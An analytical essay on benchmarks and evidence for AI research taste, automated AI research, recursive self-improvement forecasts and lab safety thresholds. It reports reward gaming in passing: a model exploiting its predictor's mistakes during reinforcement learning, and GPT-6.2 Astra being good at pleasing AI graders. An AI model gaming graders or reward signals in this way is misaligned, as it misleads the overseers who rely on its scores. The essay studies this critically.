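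Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked the same question in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, using 288 changes to programs for eight past Kaggle competitions. Opus 5.5, the best of five models, was right 82% of the time about whether a change would help or hurt. Its predictions had an R² of 0.49 with the results, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (rising and falling exactly together).

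This is enough to save many trials. If predictions and results both follow bell curves, the idea with the highest prediction beats the average idea by, on average, $\sqrt{R^2}$ times as much as the best idea does. For Opus 5.5, that factor is 0.7. In a pool of 16 ideas, the best is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the idea Opus 5.5 rates highest would be about 1.24 above it. Running that one idea would do about as well as running five or six random ideas and keeping the best, though running all 16 would still find a better one on average.

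The saving may be smaller in practice. Bansal and colleagues asked for half the ideas to make the score worse, so that the results would include both gains and losses. Choosing among ideas that are all meant to help is probably harder. Accuracy also varied between tasks. Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.94 for classifying toxic comments and 0.39 for recognising dog breeds.

Bansal and colleagues also conclude that all five models underestimate large changes. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 had typically predicted 1.2. But a perfectly calibrated forecaster with incomplete information would show the same pattern, because predictions should stay closer to the average when the forecaster is unsure. It is more useful to take predictions of a given size and check the actual results. The published figures imply that when Opus 5.5 predicted a change of one standard deviation,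 the actual change averaged about 0.8, so its predictions were slightly too extreme.

### Judging proposals without running them

Other tests of judgement involve no experiments. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can predict which of two AI safety research proposals, both written by Claude Opus 4.6, experienced researchers would prefer. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience provided the answers by scoring proposals from 1 to 5 on their own, discussing their disagreements in pairs, and then revising their scores.

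On their first attempt, the researchers' preferences matched those of other researchers 53% of the time, about the same as chance. After the discussions, agreement reached 68% among judgements that the researchers marked as strongly confident, but stayed near chance among the rest. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only pairs where one strongly confident researcher had scored the proposals at least two points apart. That left 92 pairs, built from 50 proposals.

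Other researchers would agree with the chosen answers an estimated 77% of the time. Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, and the other models were close to chance. With 92 pairs, the margin of error for each model is about ten percentage points, so Fable 5 is only narrowly better than guessing.

Part of the gap arises because, when both proposals answered the same motivating question, the models often focused on how well each one answered it, although the instructions said not to. On the 74 pairs with different questions, Fable 5 reached 69%, which implies that it got only about a quarter of the 18 same-question pairs right. Hiding the question raised models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by an average of 17 percentage points.

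The comparison with people is also uneven. In an online discussion of *TASTE*, a commenter pointed out that the researchers could discuss and revise their judgements while the models could not. One of the benchmark's creators accepted that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another commenter estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and doubted that either side had enough time or information to form a considered opinion.

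*TastyBench*, from December 2025, uses citations instead of expert opinion. It ranks 38 papers from early 2024 by how quickly each gained citations over 15 months. The papers are about using reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, to improve language models' reasoning. Models read descriptions of two papers with the results removed and chose the more promising project. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were all poor at predicting the ranking, even when the question mentioned citations.

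### What experts and citations can show

How often a model agrees with experts shows whether it could review proposals for them, which would be useful because researchers have little time to read proposals. Agreement doesn't show whether the preferred proposals would succeed, since nobody carried them out.

Experts may also be poor at predicting which research ideas will succeed. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked 25 specialists in language processing which of two ideas had done better in published tests. Five specialists judged each of 45 pairs, and their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time. Individual specialists sided with the majority 75.1% of the time, not far above the 69% or so expected if all five had guessed at random.

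Baig and colleagues' records of the discussions help explain why experts disagree. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal. In 23%, the two researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how widely a technique would work, and in 21% they gave different weight to importance, novelty and the chance of success. Rereading the proposal can correct a misreading, and an experiment could settle many of the disputes about facts. Neither can settle how much weight novelty should get, so a benchmark can decide those cases only by adopting somebody's values.

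Citations at least accumulate after a project is chosen, and they partly reflect how useful other researchers found the work, but they also reflect the authors' reputation and computing power. Every paper in *TastyBench* had at least 20 citations, so the test can't show whether a model would recognise a project that was going to fail. *TastyBench* also had no human results for comparison. It concludes that the models lacked superhuman taste but doesn't firmly say they were worse than people.

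These tests can score the same model very differently. Opus 5 was roughly level with the best experts on TasteVal and close to chance on TASTE. It may be good at choosing the next experiment and bad at judging whole projects. But TasteVal compares its choices with results, while TASTE compares them with opinions, so the two scores could differ even if it were equally good at both tasks.

### Does taste itself come from trials?

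Good judgement can let a researcher skip many experiments, but the researcher may have needed many experiments to develop it. Judgement seems to build up as people watch experiments succeed and fail, whether their own or a colleague's. It also declines, because people forget and because what they learned about one generation of models may not hold for the next. If so, a laboratory that cut its experiments to a minimum would do well only until its researchers' judgement declined.

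Thinking harder only partly removes the need for trials. Suppose the quality of a researcher's ideas follows a bell curve, and the researcher can always recognise the best one. On average, the best of 10 ideas is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 above, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above. Each tenfold increase in effort adds less than the one before. Real reasoning can do better because later ideas build on earlier ones, but it still relies on knowledge of what tends to work.

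Language models may be able to acquire research intuition without running experiments themselves. Wen and colleagues argue that people acquire it through experience, while models could acquire it more efficiently from large numbers of papers. When they tested GPT-4.1 on 1,585 pairs of ideas, it did no better than chance at predicting which idea in each pair would work better. After training on the outcomes of 6,000 older pairs, and with a tool for finding related papers, it was right 77% of the time. Training it to write out its reasoning before each answer did not help.

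On the 45 pairs that the specialists judged, the trained system scored 64.4% and the specialists scored 48.9%. The difference is only seven pairs, which is weak evidence that the system beats specialists. The evidence that it learned something from the records is much stronger, because it comes from the test on 1,585 pairs.

In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used records of actual experiments instead of papers. They collected 2,653 experiments from nine projects, such as training small language models from scratch or making a model answer faster. Claude Opus 5 then predicted how helpful further changes would be. Across five projects, the rank correlation between predictions and results averaged 0.51 without records and 0.77 with records from the same project.

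Records from other projects also helped, raising the average correlation from 0.63 to 0.73 in a separate test on five projects that all trained small language models. This result matters more for the argument about taste, because it shows that a model can apply lessons from one project to another, as an experienced researcher would. But the five projects were closely related, so the test doesn't show that the lessons would help in a different field.

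On one project, Wang and colleagues also found that records of earlier results helped far more than extra reasoning. Raising Opus 5's reasoning effort from low to maximum increased the correlation from 0.61 to 0.65, while giving it the records at low effort increased the correlation to 0.89. When they repeated the test with 13 models, the weakest model with records did better than the strongest without them.

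Better predictions also led to better research. In a simulated project with eight rounds, Opus 5 picked three of the available changes to test in each round. When it could consult 244 earlier experiments from the same project, the gain from the best of its 24 picks was 15.8% larger on average than without them. When the 244 experiments came from other projects, the gain was 11.6% larger.

These results count against the idea that researchers must run trials themselves to develop judgement. So do Bespoke Labs' one-sentence hints, which passed on much of what an earlier run had gained. But somebody still had to run the experiments. In Wang and colleagues' simulation, 244 old experiments improved the choice of 24 new ones, which isn't worthwhile for anyone who has to run both sets. The full collection took about 172,000 H100 hours, enough for 4,300 TasteVal runs. Using records on this scale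 makes sense when many later projects can share them or a laboratory already has them.

Published papers take fewer resources to use as a source, but they are biased because they mostly report what worked. Researchers often throw away records of experiments that brought no improvement, and Wang and colleagues recommend keeping them.

### How quickly does borrowed judgement go stale?

Records can mislead when circumstances change. One of Wang and colleagues' projects already used Muon, a method for adjusting a model during training. A simple statistical method looked up similar changes in other projects, where they had mostly helped, and predicted that a variant of Muon would improve the score by 0.018. The score got worse by 0.036. Opus 5, without any records, predicted a drop of 0.035, apparently because it accounted for the different starting point.

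Models trained on past results have similar limits. *MLE-World* (2026) describes one that predicted the results of machine-learning programs better than much larger models without that training. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) reports a small model that forecast the later course of training runs. On a scale where repeating the last measurement scores 0 and higher is better, it scored 0.675 on ordinary training runs but −0.311 on reinforcement learning runs.

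In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how a predictor's judgement worsens. They used reinforcement learning to train a model to propose improvements to other language models. Running every proposal would have cost millions of dollars, so they had GPT-6 Sol predict the results from 100 records of earlier experiments and used its predictions as rewards.

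At first, the predictor picked the better of two proposals 72% of the time. But the proposals changed as training went on, and by the end the predictor was right only 37% of the time, which is worse than chance. In one case, it predicted that a change to the training method would help when the change did harm. In response, the model under training proposed that kind of change more and more often, until such changes made up 79% of its proposals for that family of models.

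A human researcher should expect slower decay than this. The training process rewarded whatever the predictor overrated, so it selected for the predictor's mistakes, while a research field mostly changes for other reasons. An agent that runs only the experiments it is most confident about could still have a milder version of this problem, because it would never test the ideas it wrongly dismissed.

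Lin and colleagues prevented most of the decay by pausing a few times to run some of the proposals the predictor rated highest and add the results to its records. The predictor's accuracy ended at 61% instead of 37%. The choice of experiments mattered as much as their number. The trained model's average improvement on new tasks was 17.1 thousandths of a bit per byte when the researchers ran the top-rated proposals during these pauses, but 10.8 when they ran randomly chosen ones.

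Very few real experiments were enough. During the middle part of training, the predictor judged more than 14,000 proposals while Lin and colleagues added results from only 69 new experiments, about one for every 200 proposals.

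## What do benchmark scores show about automated research?

On TasteVal, Claude Opus 5.5 typically matched the best expert's score with less than half the computation. AI companies and forecasters watch such results closely, because an AI that could do AI research might speed up its own development, a process they call recursive self-improvement. But a good score shows that AI can automate research only if four further assumptions hold.

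A benchmark's tasks have to represent real research work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has a 16-factor scale for how messy a task is. Jaffe and Sherburn gave the tasks in their benchmark, TasteVal, an average of 7.5, compared with about 3.7 for a set METR had used to measure the length of tasks AI can complete. That puts TasteVal closer to real work than many benchmarks. But its designers did the rating, and they acknowledge that the factors their tasks lack, such as coordinating with other agents in real time, are among the most important.

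Someone has to be able to check whether an attempt succeeded. Scoring a TasteVal submission usually takes under ten minutes, but a company that tries a new way of training its largest model may wait weeks for a result. Its researchers may then disagree about whether the result is good.

A benchmark score can show how much automation would speed up research only if the skills the benchmark leaves out don't hold back the rest of the work. TasteVal doesn't test the ability to choose a problem, because its designers choose it. If choosing problems stays slow and difficult, faster experiments will help less than the score suggests.

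Finally, the results have to hold at a larger scale. Every TasteVal experiment ran on a single chip, and a change that helps a small model may do nothing for one a thousand times larger.

### Two unpublished papers

One way to test several of these assumptions together is to give an agent a real research question and ask experts to judge the answer. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) did this with two papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference but not yet public, so the agent couldn't find the answers online or remember them from training. The researchers who wrote each paper posed a central question from their own work without hinting at promising approaches, and later reviewed the agent's paper as if for the conference. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation, because the agent follows the original project without seeing it.

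One question was whether researchers can split a language model's "persona", its stable habits of behaviour, into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights. The other concerned TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The agent had to design an alarm for when TabPFN becomes less accurate on new data, without knowing the right answers for that data. The alarm also had to ignore harmless changes.

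Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in an open-source harness called OpenClaw. It had $3,000 for model use, separate credits for graphics chips, full web access and five days, which the researchers extended to six. On a scale from 1 to 6, the researchers gave the persona paper a 2 (reject) and the TabPFN paper a 1 (strong reject).

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Both papers note that the agents' first hypotheses resembled the researchers' own early ideas. The persona agent also found that training a model to imitate only the style of misaligned answers did not make it misbehave more broadly, a minor result that interested its reviewer.

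The TabPFN and persona agents both stopped exploring early. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then argued that no alarm of the required kind could work and spent the remaining time writing a paper on that claim. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy, since a few failed attempts don't show that success is impossible. The persona agent had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods, but it stopped exploring at about five hours, after some positive results with the first method.

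Both agents backtracked on small matters, rerunning experiments, adding checks and dropping claims that later tests contradicted. Neither abandoned its general direction and started again, although each could have launched a fresh copy of the model with no memory of the failed work. In about fifteen rounds of self-review, AI reviewers never accepted the agents' work, and the agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats.

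Both agents also left most of their budget for model use unspent. The persona agent used just over a third and the TabPFN agent about 40%, although their instructions encouraged them to use the rest. One of them declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its reviewer had rejected the paper again.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. Like the Opus agents, it planned its resources badly, but where they had spent too little, it used up the whole $3,000 in just over two days. Most of the money went on trying out hypotheses, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper. The agent did find a real dataset that had changed over time or place, whereas the Opus agents had relied almost entirely on artificial changes. But it also ran experiments too small to support its conclusions and contributed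 nothing new.

### How much can two rejections show?

An agent that writes an acceptable paper half the time would still fail twice in a row a quarter of the time. Before the experiment, twelve collaborators gave a median estimate of 30% for the chance of at least a weak acceptance. At that rate, two failures in a row would happen about half the time. The logs are better evidence, because the same mistakes appear in two earlier practice runs, the two main runs and the repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol.

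Bias may have made the reviews harsher, but it probably didn't change the verdicts. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the papers' research questions in their own way. David Africa's notes on the persona paper include an aside, marked as one to leave out of a real review, that the agent had missed the point of his team's paper. But the agents' AI reviewers, which had not seen the original papers, made many of the same criticisms, such as that the agent had picked its traits by hand. Both papers also broke the conference's page limit.

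The evaluation also had no human comparison. NeurIPS rejects most submissions, and the original authors had worked on their papers for months. A good researcher with six days and the same equipment might have failed too. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the agents didn't use the resources they had, and that the reviewers objected more to the choice of experiments than to their number. That is a fair answer about resources, but it doesn't show how a person would have done.

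The set-up may have contributed to the failures. A bug in OpenClaw forced the TabPFN agent to restart its session 14 times and the persona agent five times, and each restart erased some of the agent's working memory. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, because the two papers had the same faults despite the difference in restarts. The agents also had to submit a paper and could not just report that they had failed, which may have pushed them toward writing up negative results.

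Finally, some members of the core team are known for thinking that runaway self-improvement is unlikely to come soon, and they disclose this as a possible bias. It matters most in interpreting the logs, which takes a lot of judgement. Even the coauthors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, lacked judgement or stuck to an early conclusion.

Newer models may well do better. On TasteVal, Opus 5.5 was more than twice as efficient as Opus 4.8, so models' ability to choose experiments has improved quickly. The team couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model at the time, Fable 5, because the company had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. The team planned to repeat the tests with newer models, but in November it was still citing the original two cases.

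Other evidence on newer models is mixed. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, by thezvi (2026), describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems and very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, but poor at working out what the user wants. This is a reviewer's impression, but it suggests that a model can get better at solving hard problems without getting better at judging which problem to solve.

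### Are checkable tasks enough?

If most progress in AI research comes from work that a program can score, agents could still transform the field without being able to write a good NeurIPS paper. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much frontier development depends on open-ended research.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, think that progress on checkable tasks won't be enough, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable and open-ended tasks. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an AI as Normal Technology essay by members of the shadow-evaluation team, explains that agents can make a program faster or cheaper through repeated small improvements because each gain is easy to measure. It predicts that progress on such tasks will be quick but probably won't lead to explosive progress across AI research.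 In open-ended research, an agent has to find out which question is worth asking before it can improve a score step by step.

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away, but recent progress in domains with checkable answers, especially mathematics, changed his mind.

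The analogy with mathematics works for part of AI development. Training loss, running speed and memory use all give an agent a number to improve, much as a proof checker shows it whether a proof is valid. The analogy works less well for deciding which ability to pursue next, or whether a benchmark gain will be useful to anyone. Patel himself had made a similar point in March, observing in his introduction to the interview *Terence Tao* that a correct scientific idea can take decades to confirm. Copernicus's circular orbits predicted the planets' positions less accurately than the Earth-centred system they eventually replaced, so an agent rewarded for accuracy would have rejected them. AI research usually gets its answers much faster than astronomy did, but a promising method can look worse than an old one until someone has spent months tuning it.

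Patel (2026) also concedes to the sceptics in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that current models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive in real jobs. Automating AI research might therefore come well before, or without, automating most other work.

Some researchers doubt that originality is much of an obstacle. *Revisiting bottlenecks in automated AI research* describes one researcher's attempts to have models reproduce an old paper on evolving three-dimensional shapes. The models still had trouble debugging and judging the shapes by eye, and they had not come up with ideas as neat as the paper's. The researcher expected the practical problems to be solved within a year, and suggested that ideas and taste might not matter much to automated research overall.

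The disagreement is partly about how much progress is possible without new ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn distinguish shallow and moderate optimization, such as tuning settings and adapting known methods, from deeper optimization, which requires new ideas. They think the shallower kinds have driven most of the progress on TasteVal. They cite *An apple-picking model of AI R&D*, by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty (2026), for the view that AI research benchmarks in general show the same pattern and for the claim that proposing new ideas is key to self-sustaining acceleration.

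The orchard in that title illustrates the worry that an agent excellent at shallow optimization could produce a burst of progress that then fades. If 600 of an orchard's 1,000 apples hang within reach of the ground, pickers who work ten times as fast will clear those 600 in a tenth of the time, but they still need a ladder for the other 400. The burst might last, however, if new tuning work keeps appearing, as it does when a new chip or larger model makes some old settings wrong.

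Agents also seem to be attempting slightly more ambitious changes. In TasteVal, at most one in 30 of any model's submissions changed the structure of a known component before GPT-5.6 Sol. Such submissions have since become more common.

Some open-ended work could also become checkable. The AI reviewers in the shadow evaluations rejected nearly everything the agents wrote, and Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable reviewer could supply a training signal for research. But both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejects every paper would have done just as well. If the reviewer can't recognise good work, training against it would teach agents to please the reviewer rather than to do good research.

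### What happens to the slowest part?

The AI as Normal Technology essay appeals to Amdahl's law, a formula from computing for how much a whole job speeds up when only part of it does. If a share f of the work becomes s times as fast, and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}.$$

If a research project takes 100 days and AI does 80 days of the work a hundred times as fast, those 80 days shrink to 0.8. The other 20 remain, so the project takes 20.8 days, which is about 4.8 times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would be only five times as fast.

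| Share of the work that becomes 100 times as fast | Speed-up of the whole |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 |
| 50% | 2.0 |
| 80% | 4.8 |
| 95% | 16.8 |
| 99% | 50.3 |

The essay concludes that with many stubborn bottlenecks, a hundredfold speed-up would have only a small effect overall. That effect depends heavily on the share of the work that AI automates. An overall speed-up of 1.2 times is modest, but one of 4.8 times would fit nearly five years of progress into one. Once AI has taken over 80% of the work, speeding up the rest also becomes very valuable. Halving the 20 days of work that AI hasn't automated would cut the project from 20.8 days to 10.8, whereas making the automated part a thousand times as fast would save less than one day.

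Amdahl's law assumes that the slow part stays the same size, but in research it may shrink or grow. If the 20 days are spent waiting for experiments, an agent with better judgement could shorten them by running fewer experiments. The slow part could grow if fast agents produce more results than people can check.

Figures from inside Anthropic show how large gains for individuals can coexist with smaller ones for a company. METR examined internal data there for about 11 weeks and published its findings on November 5. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5–2.8). Employees using the strongest internal model reported being about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026)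 adds that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, and considered the employee polls very weak evidence.

If AI accounts for 80% of the gain, it raised the pace by a factor of about 1.7. By Amdahl's law, the result would be the same if AI made 45% of the work 12 times as fast and didn't speed up the rest. So the employees could be right about the tasks they had in mind even if the company is moving less than twice as fast.

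METR's estimate is better evidence about automated research than a benchmark for agents, because it concerns what happened in a real company. But it doesn't settle the dispute over checkable tasks. Infobae notes that METR measures progress with tasks that are easy to check, which may overstate the real improvement. The estimate shows that AI is helping Anthropic build models that do better on well-defined tasks, but open-ended research might be speeding up much less.

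### Anthropic's 26%

Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate, published that September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, is based on ratings of the work by Anthropic's own models. People supervised the work Claude led, so the figure doesn't measure fully autonomous research.

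A percentage like this depends on what counts as leading. One rater might say Claude led if it planned and ran an experiment that a person requested, while another might require Claude to have chosen the question. AI judges differed in strictness even on ARE-bench's narrow checklist items, and there is much more room for disagreement about who led a project.

Claude's share of the work also depends on the unit of measurement. Suppose a team finishes 100 pieces of work in a month. Claude leads 26 that would each take a person an hour, and people lead 74 that each take eight hours. Claude's share is 26% by number but about 4% by working time. The rise from under 1% to 26% is therefore more informative than the 26% itself, if the raters and the definition stayed the same.

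The figure also can't be converted directly into a speed-up. If 26% of the original work took no time, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. METR's later estimate implies a larger effect from AI, probably because Claude also helps with work that people lead. Anthropic's researchers told METR that this kind of help was driving progress more than independent contributions were, though METR saw signs that independent work would soon matter more. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

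### From TasteVal to a forecast

Jaffe and Sherburn put their results into the AI Futures Model, which simulates when AI will automate coding and then the rest of AI research. In this model, the pace of progress after AI has automated coding depends strongly on how quickly research taste improves. The model's creators describe a possible "taste-only singularity", in which better taste alone makes each doubling of AI's contribution to research come sooner than the last.

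The Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability, links TasteVal to the forecasting model. Since December 2025, TasteVal's compute multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 points on this index. The August 2026 settings of forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo imply a doubling about every 8 points. When Jaffe and Sherburn replaced 8 with 4.6 and ran 10,000 simulations, the share with a taste-only singularity rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028.

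They call this a naive extrapolation and don't present it as a forecast. It assumes the recent trend will continue, although the multiplier previously doubled only every 15.7 points. It also assumes that skills TasteVal doesn't measure, such as choosing problems, improve equally fast, and that taste improves as quickly in large-scale research as on single-chip tasks with a clear score.

There is weak evidence for that last assumption, based on very little data. Hiding the scoring program reduced the efficiency of an older and a newer model by similar proportions, so the rate of improvement between them stayed roughly the same.

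The result is less certain than the two headline percentages suggest. The 95% interval for the 4.6 points runs from 3.1 to 8.8, which includes Kokotajlo's original value of 8. TasteVal's data therefore point toward faster growth but don't rule out that value, which gave an answer of 51%.

Jaffe and Sherburn tried a second model, from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026). If AI does all the research, progress becomes self-sustaining across most of the range of returns to better researchers that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible. If a third of research spending still goes to people, this happens only in the upper half of the range. It doesn't happen at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. As with Amdahl's law, the result depends heavily on the part of research that AI hasn't taken over.

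Forecasters have since changed their views for other reasons. After METR's report on Anthropic, Kokotajlo's baseline scenario put the intelligence explosion in 2027, according to *AI #194*, by thezvi. The August settings no longer describe what he expects.

### Thresholds in safety frameworks

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework that ties stronger precautions to dangerous abilities. All three treat automated AI research as an ability to track, so a benchmark score could affect whether a company releases a model or how it protects the model.

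OpenAI's April 2025 framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "high" level if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. It reaches the "critical" level if it can work as a superhuman research scientist, or if it can help produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, with that pace lasting several months in a row.

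TasteVal could help to identify a superhuman research scientist, but Opus 5.5 has already beaten its expert baseline, and it tests only part of the job. A company that also required an acceptable paper in a shadow evaluation would be using a much stricter test. The fivefold speed-up, by contrast, depends on the company's actual pace. By Amdahl's law, if a fifth of the original work stayed as slow as before, AI could never quite achieve a fivefold speed-up, however well it scored on the other four-fifths.

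Nobody can confirm that a threshold based on actual pace has been crossed until the acceleration has lasted for months. Benchmarks can give an earlier warning, but they require more assumptions.

Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, Ajeya Cotra of METR read her colleagues' report alongside the policy and thought Anthropic had apparently already crossed the threshold. McCandlish said the company would publish its own analysis, including where it stood against the policy.

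Outsiders can't easily check either judgement. METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that it "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. But Anthropic removed from METR's own report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. McCandlish argued that publishing it would show competitors how to speed up too.
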